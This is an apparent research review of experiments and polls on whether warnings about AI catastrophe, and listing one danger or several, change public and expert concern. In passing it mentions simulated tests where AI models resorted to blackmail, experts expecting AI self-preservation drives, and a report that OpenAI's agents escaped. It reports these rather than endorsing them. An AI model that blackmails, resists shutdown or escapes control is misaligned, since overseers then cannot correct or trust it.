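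People may have taken "How serious are the side effects?" to be a question about the typical side effect, in which case a lower answer is correct. That may explain part of the result, but participants in the Concerta experiment also rated how safe the drug would be to take, and those who were also shown the minor side effects rated it safer (3.47 against 3.14). Extra side effects can't make a drug safer, so at least some people were making a mistake.

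The evidence that dilution helps sell drugs is weaker. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* states that the lower severity ratings led people to prefer the drug and to be willing to pay more for it. But in the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments, people who saw the longer list did not rate the drug as significantly more attractive overall. Sivanathan and Kakkar found only an indirect effect, in which the longer list lowered the severity ratings and people who gave lower ratings tended to like the drug more.

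### Which lists raise concern?

A list seems to raise concern when the new items are at least as grave as the ones people already have in mind, and to lower it when they are much less grave. In the insurance questions, every cause of death on a flight is equally fatal, so naming one can remind people of a way to die without making death seem any milder. In the drug advertisements, dry mouth is far milder than liver damage and doesn't remind anyone of a serious harm they had overlooked. The medical students who recommended more brain scans when a list included graver diagnoses also fit this pattern.

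Both groups in each of Sivanathan and Kakkar's experiments saw the same serious side effects, so the results are evidence against padding a list with minor ones, but they don't show that a single danger is more alarming than four equally grave ones. A warning about AI would risk seeming less serious if it listed awkward chatbot mistakes alongside human extinction, but probably not if it listed engineered pandemics instead.

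Familiarity might also matter, since almost everyone has had a headache but few people have thought about how waste could leak from a salt bed. However, the familiar items were usually also the mild ones, and none of the experiments separated the effect of familiarity from that of mildness.

Minor side effects are often the most common, which complicates the comparison. Adding them to a list raises the chance of having some side effect but lowers the average severity, and participants in the drug experiments judged severity. The same text can also make a danger seem greater on one question and smaller on another. In a 1980 experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people read one of two leaflets about an unnamed drug (a contraceptive pill). Readers of the patients' leaflet thought the drug made death from blood clots 5.1 times as likely, while readers of the doctors' leaflet thought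 2.5 times. Yet readers of the patients' leaflet estimated a much lower overall death rate, 1 in 40,000 against 1 in 2,000. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the typical rates of death and illness in the patients' leaflet, which showed that the danger was small even after a large relative increase.

People may also react differently to many small risks when they see the total. A fatal accident happens about once in 3.5 million car trips, so wearing a seat belt on any one trip seems hardly worth the trouble. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed rises to about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury to about a third. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip. The study measured attitudes, and Slovic and colleagues left open whether people would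 actually wear seat belts as a result.

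## Do stories of AI catastrophe raise public concern?

People tend to report more concern about AI after reading or watching a warning that it could cause a catastrophe. Most experiments and surveys since 2022 have found this, whether the warning was a set of headlines, a television clip or a public talk. But nearly all of them compared a warning with no warning, or compared people's answers before and after one. They therefore don't show whether a warning about several dangers would raise concern more than, less than or as much as a warning about one, such as an AI system escaping. Many of the warnings also mixed several dangers.

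### News items in the months after ChatGPT

Some of the earliest tests came from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. Its *Paper Summary* describes surveys of 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands in December 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read or watched one news item about the danger, then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

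An average rise of about 7 points could mean that everyone moved by 7 points, or that one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest didn't change. In the Existential Risk Observatory's second test, described in *AI X-risk in the News*, the median rose much less than the mean for several news items, which suggests that large changes by a minority contributed to the average rise.

The second test took place in April 2023 with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items. This time participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10.

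| News item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |

The Fox News video raised probability estimates about twice as much as the *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy, but it raised concern only about half as much. So a warning that makes people think the danger is much more likely may do little to increase their concern, although with 50 people per item, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

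The Observatory thinks trusted outlets have more effect. Over 80% of participants placed some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. Trust may be part of the explanation, but the two articles in *Time* raised estimates by different amounts, 11 points and 4 points.

The Observatory also asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction, and counted its message as effective if they added AI or moved it up their list. In the first test, 40% did so on average. This is weak evidence of what people believe, because someone who has just watched a video about AI ending humanity will think of AI when asked about extinction, even if they found the video ridiculous.

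Neither test had a control group, so some of the rise may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The problem is worse when people report their own change of mind, because they can easily claim one, and an advocate who has just explained a danger is plainly hoping they will. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes with material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said that their concern had increased.

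### Do catastrophe headlines distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *The Day After Tomorrow* seemed to cause similar crowding out among German viewers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the critics' claim between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

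The researchers randomly assigned people to see five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate risks, five about benefits, or none. Each headline came with a few opening lines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and openings to read like the *New York Times*.

In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points, equivalent to one reader in four moving up a single step. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That is a smaller fraction of the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested (69 across the three experiments).

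These ratings are hard to interpret because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A reader could come to think AI more capable of destroying humanity without thinking that it will. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. But the rise in existential concern they report comes from the original question.

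They found no consistent sign of distraction:

- Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms went *up* slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18 points out of five. The third found a smaller rise that could be chance.
- In the second experiment, people who saw catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, just short of significance after correction. In the larger third experiment this drop disappeared.
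- Whichever headlines they saw, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that talking about long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. This modest conclusion seems right, but the experiments could miss such an effect because participants rated harms that the researchers had named. A question about biased decisions reminds people of biased decisions, and participants could raise one rating without lowering another. The German cinema-goers had to pick the worst consequences from a list, and in that study the film did displace other dangers.

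Newspapers and governments also have to choose which risks to cover or fund, because front pages and research budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider field, treats the results as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

Stories can widen the range of harms that people think of. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, a 2025 paper, sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. In the control group, three types (damage to health, loss of services and breaches of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. By the paper's measure of diversity, the control group's answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across 5 types. The figure was about 8 for people who only read stories and about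 13 for people who also discussed them.

The topic was medical software, and much of the effect seems to have come from discussion. Still, the result counts against the idea that a story always limits people's view of a danger to what happens in its plot. A story may work as a starting point if someone then asks the audience what else could go wrong.

### A packet of warnings in 2026

Reading a long warning seems to raise concern more than glancing at headlines does. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes what readers believe about it. This wording made little or no difference. That result is informative only if some text can shift people's answers in one sitting, so the researchers added a "Doomsday" packet as a check on their method.

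The packet had seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published pieces: an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the technology's dangers, and Anthropic's account of simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Between January and May 2026, 100 Americans with no background in computer science read the packet. The results include the 97 who passed a comprehension test.

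On a five-point scale, their average view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, where lower is more negative. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had shifted than if they hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, the same ratio was about 37.

Surprisingly, agreement that humans could lose control of AI fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, probably because the questions changed. Before reading, people rated mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that humans might become unable to turn off advanced systems. The questions about safety testing also changed.

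The other four groups in the experiment provide a comparison, because they answered the same questions before and after reading neutral articles. Two groups read about language models and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products.

| Average change on a five-point scale | Doomsday packet | Language-model articles (two versions) | Recommendation-system articles (two versions) |
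|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.13 and +0.13 | +0.10 and +0.05 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.18 and +0.27 | +0.16 and +0.13 |
| Humans could lose control | −0.14 | −0.29 and −0.41 | −0.75 and −0.69 |

Compared with each of the neutral groups, the Doomsday readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, by roughly half a point. Their fear of losing control also fell less. So the packet probably did raise that fear, but the harder questions hid the increase. Hou and colleagues tested the Doomsday group only against its own earlier answers, so there is no margin of error for these gaps. Part of the gap may also come from the neutral groups being reassured, since reading about how Netflix suggests films could make AI seem less threatening.

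Half a point is about twice the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, though the questions were different. Perhaps seven pages persuade more than five headlines, or perhaps opinion was easier to move in 2026 than in 2024. The packet was also much closer to a warning about several routes to catastrophe than to a single scenario. It covered hackable systems, drifting goals, blackmail and floods of false information. Nobody tested the effect of any one of these alone, or asked readers how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

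### One victim or a statistic

An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia compared two ways of describing the same danger. Each person read one short story, which the researchers had drafted with ChatGPT in 2023. The topics included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and an AI-designed chemical weapon. For each topic, one version followed an individual victim and the other gave statistics about the scale of the harm.

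Concern rose after every version. It rose slightly more when the story had an individual victim, but only by 0.06 points on the rating scale. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and in the statistical analysis vividness accounted for about two thirds of the difference. Older research on persuasion also found modest effects of vividness. However, the researchers did not assign vividness separately, so readers who were already worried might have rated the stories as more vivid because of their worry.

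Most of the topics were harms that have already happened, so victims are easy to find, whereas extinction has no victims yet. But the most compelling version was a hypothetical story about one person poisoned by an AI-designed nerve agent. A writer can apparently describe a future danger through the story of one victim and still be taken seriously, at least when the weapon is a familiar kind.

### Fear, hope and support for action

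A frightening article may raise perceived risk without being the best way to win support for a policy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. ("X-risk" means existential risk.) She based several of her questions on opinion polls from 2023, so her results too reflect attitudes from some years ago.

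A control group read nothing about the danger. The other three groups each read an article explaining that AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or it got out of control. One article focused on the risks, one stressed promising ways to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk "extremely low". The article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

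The pattern was different for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal AI agency. Average support was highest for the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Roniger found that readers thought the hopeful article was more credible than the fearful one and were more inclined to believe regulation would work after reading it. This makes sense because someone who fears AI but thinks laws are useless has little reason to support regulation.

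People who were more afraid also tended to support regulation more, so the hopeful article didn't succeed by calming people down. It seems to have lost some support by being less frightening and gained more by making regulation look effective. The study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Roniger acknowledges the study's faults, including that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

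Commenting on the results, Roniger notes that Republicans already saw a higher risk but supported regulation less. If their objection is to federal agencies, more alarming stories would probably do little to persuade them to support it.

### Newcomers and experts

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after it. The median estimate that AI would cause human extinction, or leave humanity severely and permanently disempowered, rose from 50% to 70%. (The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.)

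The median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median therefore jumps 20 points when the middle respondent moves up from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice.

The audience was also very unusual. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5%, on a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. About 180 people attended, so the results leave out about half of the audience. Soares gave the talk and co-authored both the book and the study.

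At the event, Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for about 35. Kestin raised the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. Estimates rose even though the audience had heard such counterarguments.

The people who reported knowing least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who said they had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. We would expect this pattern if newcomers learn from an explanation how a disaster could happen, while experts learn nothing new. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just heard many surprising arguments might decide that they had known very little before.

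Experts were hard to persuade in another study too. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) The study randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and Joy's was the essay that helped to make grey goo famous. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future of AI, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction.

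The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and Field found no significant difference between the readings. Aschenbrenner's scenario is the reading most like *AI 2027*, so the result is some evidence against assuming that a gripping forecast will persuade specialists. That evidence is weak because only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text, and groups of that size would miss a modest effect.

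Russell's text, an argument from a respected authority, got the best ratings for being plausible and convincing. When Field asked what was wrong with the readings, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a trend line into the future. A specialist could reject the story on either ground and still worry that AI could be dangerous.

### Do people mean it, and does it last?

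Anyone who reads a warning about AI and then rates its danger can guess which answer the researcher wants. Anonymity reduces embarrassment but not the wish to be helpful. A control group doesn't remove this bias, because only the people who read the warning feel pressure to give that answer.

The answers give some reason to think that people weren't just being polite. Hou and colleagues' readers became gloomier about AI's effect on society, but their views on whether AI would replace doctors and teachers hardly changed overall. At Harvard, most people kept their first estimate even with the author in the room. If participants had only wanted to please, more of them would probably have changed their answers, and on more questions.

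It is much less clear how long the changes last, because none of these studies followed up with participants weeks later. The Observatory cites earlier research, on topics other than AI, in which about half of such effects persisted. Some viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* in Norwich said their sense of urgency had gone within a month. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction stayed flat through three years of prominent warnings. That is hard to reconcile with large, lasting effects, although good experiences with AI may have offset them.

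The participants weren't typical of the public. Most of these experiments recruited from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 43% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 26% were Republicans or leaned Republican. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the effect could be a different size among people who would never sign up to read about technology for an hour.

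Reactions to AI warnings may also have changed since these tests were run. The newest test finished in May 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and before the resignation that dominated the news in September. A story that sounded like science fiction to participants in 2023 might now remind them of real events they have read about.

Even a sincere and lasting change in concern may not lead to action. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, which is closer to action than a rating, but their published article concentrates on the ratings. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Americans who read that AI might soon automate their work predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed. In the message tests reported in *From Catastrophic to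 Concrete* (2025), messages about existential risk mobilised people less than those on any other theme.

One reason may be that feeling closer to a danger is easier than changing one's mind about what to do. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments in which people worked with an AI to imagine how a distant policy risk, though not AI catastrophe, could affect their own lives. The scenarios made the risks feel closer but changed attitudes less reliably. Some participants found the details implausible. One thought a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist was unrealistic in any situation, especially for something as urgent as cancer. Others found the wait believable but did not believe that science funding had caused it.

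## Does it matter which AI danger is described, or how many?

Arguments about some AI dangers seem to persuade people more than arguments about others, although the evidence is thin. In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or take away most of its power, read one short argument, and then estimated again. Its report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, calls the results "very confusing".

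Ten of the eleven arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The eleventh was a control. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, excluding the music argument. Estimates were already high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

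| Effect on estimates | What the arguments claimed |
|---|---|
| Raised them most | AI gives some people the power to create a future that others find catastrophic; AI speeds up harmful technologies and puts them in more hands; events move too fast for humans to steer |
| Raised them less | AI comes to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals; capable AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare; humans lose control by leaving decisions to more competent machines |
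| Did poorly | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside; competition pushes everyone towards outcomes that nobody wants; anything with very large effects brings large risks; AI will contribute a lot to music |
| Did worst | Experts see a substantial chance of extinction or a similar disaster |

According to AI Impacts, the three best arguments are about normal human processes that get out of hand, and the next three are about "bad new agents". This fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more Americans worried about human misuse than about AI agents. But only about 45 people read each argument in the main round. If 9 people in a typical group raised their estimate and 7 lowered it, two or three different answers could change the ranking. The survey also wasn't designed to compare these two kinds of danger.

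The music argument's results are the best reason to distrust the ranking. It was the third worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

The argument from expert opinion may have failed because it gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, as a reader suggested in the comments. Someone who had just said 24% could reasonably lower their estimate after learning that experts said 5%, or could have lowered it by anchoring on that number. Either way, a warning that includes a number can reassure people whose own estimate was higher.

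### Counterarguments and answer formats

In the first round, each argument came with a few counterarguments. For example, the comparison with humans' power over other animals was followed by the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to dominate them. Of the 40 people in this round, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 80 surveys. Estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, which had no counterarguments.

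Support theory predicts such a fall, because reasons to expect safety make the alternative to catastrophe seem more likely. But the comparison is between rounds, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments. At Nate Soares's Harvard talk, estimates rose even though his interviewer raised objections, perhaps because Soares could answer them. Another commenter on the AI Impacts survey proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, which would test this explanation.

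The way people gave their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders raised and lowered their estimates more often, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. AI Impacts suspects that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

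The buttons also make the average rise of 1.3 points hard to interpret. AI Impacts counted each range as roughly its geometric mean, so 1–5% became about 2% and 5–25% became about 11%. A person who moved from the first of these ranges to the second was therefore counted as rising about 9 points, even if their actual estimate rose only from 4% to 6%.

The survey is better evidence of which *reasons* persuade people than of which *routes* to catastrophe do. AI Impacts acknowledges that its arguments often don't point to independent scenarios, and that some describe the same route using different concepts. For example, a hostile "second species" and a capable system with bad goals could be the same machine. The argument from expert opinion doesn't describe a route.

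### Which messages make people want to act?

People can find a danger believable and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* measured willingness to act by having 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages about AI in October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing which of four randomly selected messages was most likely, and which least likely, to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a politician.

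Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then those about weapons of mass destruction. People chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst more often than as the best, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice shows how strong each message is relative to the others, but not how strong it is on its own. The scores could look the same whether every message would have persuaded people to sign a petition or none would. The test also didn't measure how likely people thought each danger was. A parent might think extinction quite likely but choose a message about children because protecting them from chatbots seems like something a politician could do.

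Other polls suggest that levels of concern differ less between the themes. In a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also puts concern about losing control of AI at around 60%, based on various polls. If those figures are right, a lack of concern doesn't explain why extinction did badly in the message test.

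Philip Trippenbach and his three co-authors suggest several reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They admit that no direct experimental evidence supports these explanations in the case of AI. They also argue for winning people over by talking about jobs and children, then directing the resulting pressure towards rules, such as safety testing and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. The test supports the first half of this strategy. The second half, that worry about jobs would lead to rules against catastrophe, is a political guess, as they largely concede.

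Messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction, although both dangers involve mass death. One possible reason is that weapons are a familiar means of disaster, while "extinction" doesn't specify how it would happen. But each theme had only three messages, so their wording may have mattered as much as the danger they described. Worries about global security may also have helped the messages about weapons.

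Vivid wording did not reliably help. A short, story-like message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real scored badly enough to lower the average for the mental health messages. For jobs and children, plain statements of the risk did better than emotional stories that felt remote from people's lives.

Real stories may work differently. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and that year's international summit on AI safety. They rose in August 2025, when the news covered a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Coverage of this death may have raised more interest in regulation than the warnings about extinction did, but the case was real as well as vivid, so vividness alone may not explain the rise. Searching for "AI regulation" also doesn't show that someone would support a law.

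### Which failures do people notice?

People who have to imagine what could go wrong may miss dangers they would readily accept if someone named them. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with everyday failures of chatbots and image generators. In August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 960 Americans to one of 24 situations involving an invented chatbot called Waso. In one, the participant asks Waso for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Half read only the situation and had to think of something that could go wrong. The other half also read about a failure, such as Waso suggesting a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts.

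When asked to think of a failure, people mostly thought of bad answers. About 28% of their responses mentioned poor quality and 27% mentioned invented facts. They rarely mentioned malicious use or the misuse of other people's data, although both are common in public records of AI incidents. Li and colleagues think people notice the failures they run into themselves, and 93% of the participants used AI tools. Most of the situations also put the participant in the role of the user, which may have discouraged them from imagining a user with bad intentions.

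The failures that came to mind most often differed from the ones people judged most likely. Failures caused by how people use AI tended to get the highest likelihood ratings from participants who read about them. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays called it very likely, while only one person who read about a chatbot answering with gibberish did. About 20 people saw each version, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the gap between essays and gibberish was large.

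These two results don't match, which suggests that people don't judge likelihood only by what comes to mind first. They may be ready to believe a warning about a danger they hadn't thought of. Li and colleagues point out that some of the mismatch may come from how they wrote the situations.

In a given situation, participants named similar harms whether or not they had read about a failure. Someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy can think of injury without reading about it first. An AI takeover is much less familiar, so describing how it would happen could have more effect on the harms people expect.

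Participants judged most of the failures likely, but they tended to rate injury and death as less likely than milder harms. Li and colleagues contrast the high ratings with an earlier study in which people thought most chatbot risks unlikely, and suggest that concrete situations make risks easier to relate to. The question may also explain part of the difference, because it asked how likely the failure "or something similar" was to happen in the real world. A single case anywhere would justify a high rating, and many of the situations came from real incidents.

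### How often do people think of AI without a prompt?

In summer 2024, 1,452 British adults listed the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) estimates from their answers that 9% of the public would name AI. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%).

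When YouGov gave British people a list of possible causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, 17% chose AI. AI's share in the later survey was about half as large, even though nearly everyone wrote down three causes, compared with an average of about two chosen in YouGov's, which should have raised it. Elsey and Moss suggest that many people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, but then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. A warning that names AI would bring the danger to the first group's attention, while it would mainly make the second group feel freer to mention it.

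American surveys complicate this explanation. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16% of respondents chose AI from a list of 11 causes. Four months later, a larger share named AI without being given a list.

| What Americans had to do | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name three events that could cause extinction | December 2025 | 24% named AI | Existential Risk Observatory |
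| Choose up to three likely causes from a list | August 2025 | 16% chose AI | YouGov |
| Say how concerned they were about AI ending the human race | June 2025 | 43% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| Say how likely AI was to cause extinction | May–June 2026 | 27% called it likely | Jain |

The two YouGov surveys were less than two months apart, so the gap between 43% and 16% comes almost entirely from the difference in the questions. A person can be concerned about any number of dangers, but respondents choosing from the list had to weigh AI against other dangers, including nuclear war, which 55% chose. The 24% is harder to compare with the other figures because the Observatory surveyed 300 people on Prolific and asked everyone for three answers.

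When the Existential Risk Observatory repeated its question over several years, the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. It suspects that faster progress in AI and that summer's incidents caused the latest jump. It cautions that the method is rough and that some participants don't take the question seriously.

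Between 2023 and spring 2026, YouGov's direct question about the end of the human race showed almost no change in concern. Unprompted mentions of AI at least doubled over roughly the same period. AI therefore seems to come to mind more easily as a cause of extinction without worrying many more people when a pollster names it. Someone who tracked only unprompted answers would see growing alarm, and someone who tracked only the direct question would see none. (The samples differ, so some of the contrast may come from who took part.)

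### Which dangers do experts find convincing?

University College London researchers asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% of 3,718 answers named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Another 4% mentioned keeping AI under control or in line with human values.

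Karanam sees this as a corrective to headlines about extinction. But the question asked for people's biggest worry, so those who named something else may still have taken the danger seriously. In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overblown. Others see advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and they expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 51% expected such drives to emerge, and 35% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI.

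These beliefs could determine which warnings an expert finds convincing. Someone in the first cluster will reject an escape story at its first step, but could still accept that a terrorist might use a controllable AI tool to make a virus. One of Field's participants thought the biggest misconception was that catastrophe comes from rogue AI, when it could come from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", which resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically. Field's experiment gives little evidence on whether such people respond better to a different danger. One of its four readings, the *Wired* article, was about blocking malicious uses of AI, but Field used it as a baseline because it avoided the subject of existential risk.

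Experts who knew more about AI safety research were less likely to see AI as just a tool. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

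### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read about either one route to AI catastrophe or several, and then compared how likely they thought a catastrophe was. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* came fairly close. It compared stories about individual victims with statistics, and the stories covered several dangers, but each person read only one. AI Impacts also gave each person only one argument. The message test showed everyone many messages but asked which was best, so it didn't measure their combined effect.

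Expert surveys that cover many dangers have a different limitation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk, each as a separate item. Such judgments can add up to a far higher total than people would give for the danger as a whole, as the search planners' estimates did.

We therefore don't know whether describing a second or third AI danger strengthens, weakens or doesn't change the effect of the first. Varied examples raised people's probability estimates in experiments about travel and lotteries, but nobody seems to have tested this with AI catastrophe. The AI Impacts survey also doesn't show whether listing several dangers makes a warning harder to rebut. Each person read only one argument before seeing counterarguments to it, so nobody had a second argument to rely on.

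A good experiment would need more than two groups. Suppose one group reads about an escaped AI system and another reads about an escape, an engineered virus and an accidental war. If the second group gives a higher estimate of the risk, the virus alone might be responsible. Adding groups that read only about the virus or only about the war would let researchers compare the list with the most persuasive single danger. They would also have to decide whether to keep all the texts the same length, which leaves less detail for each danger on the list, or describe every danger in equal detail, which makes the list three times as long.

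The experiment would also have to be large. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, a four-in-five chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups requires about 1,100 people in each. The AI Impacts survey had about 45 per argument. Asking people for estimates both before and after reading would reduce the number needed, but it may also encourage them to repeat their first answer, as 65% did in that survey.
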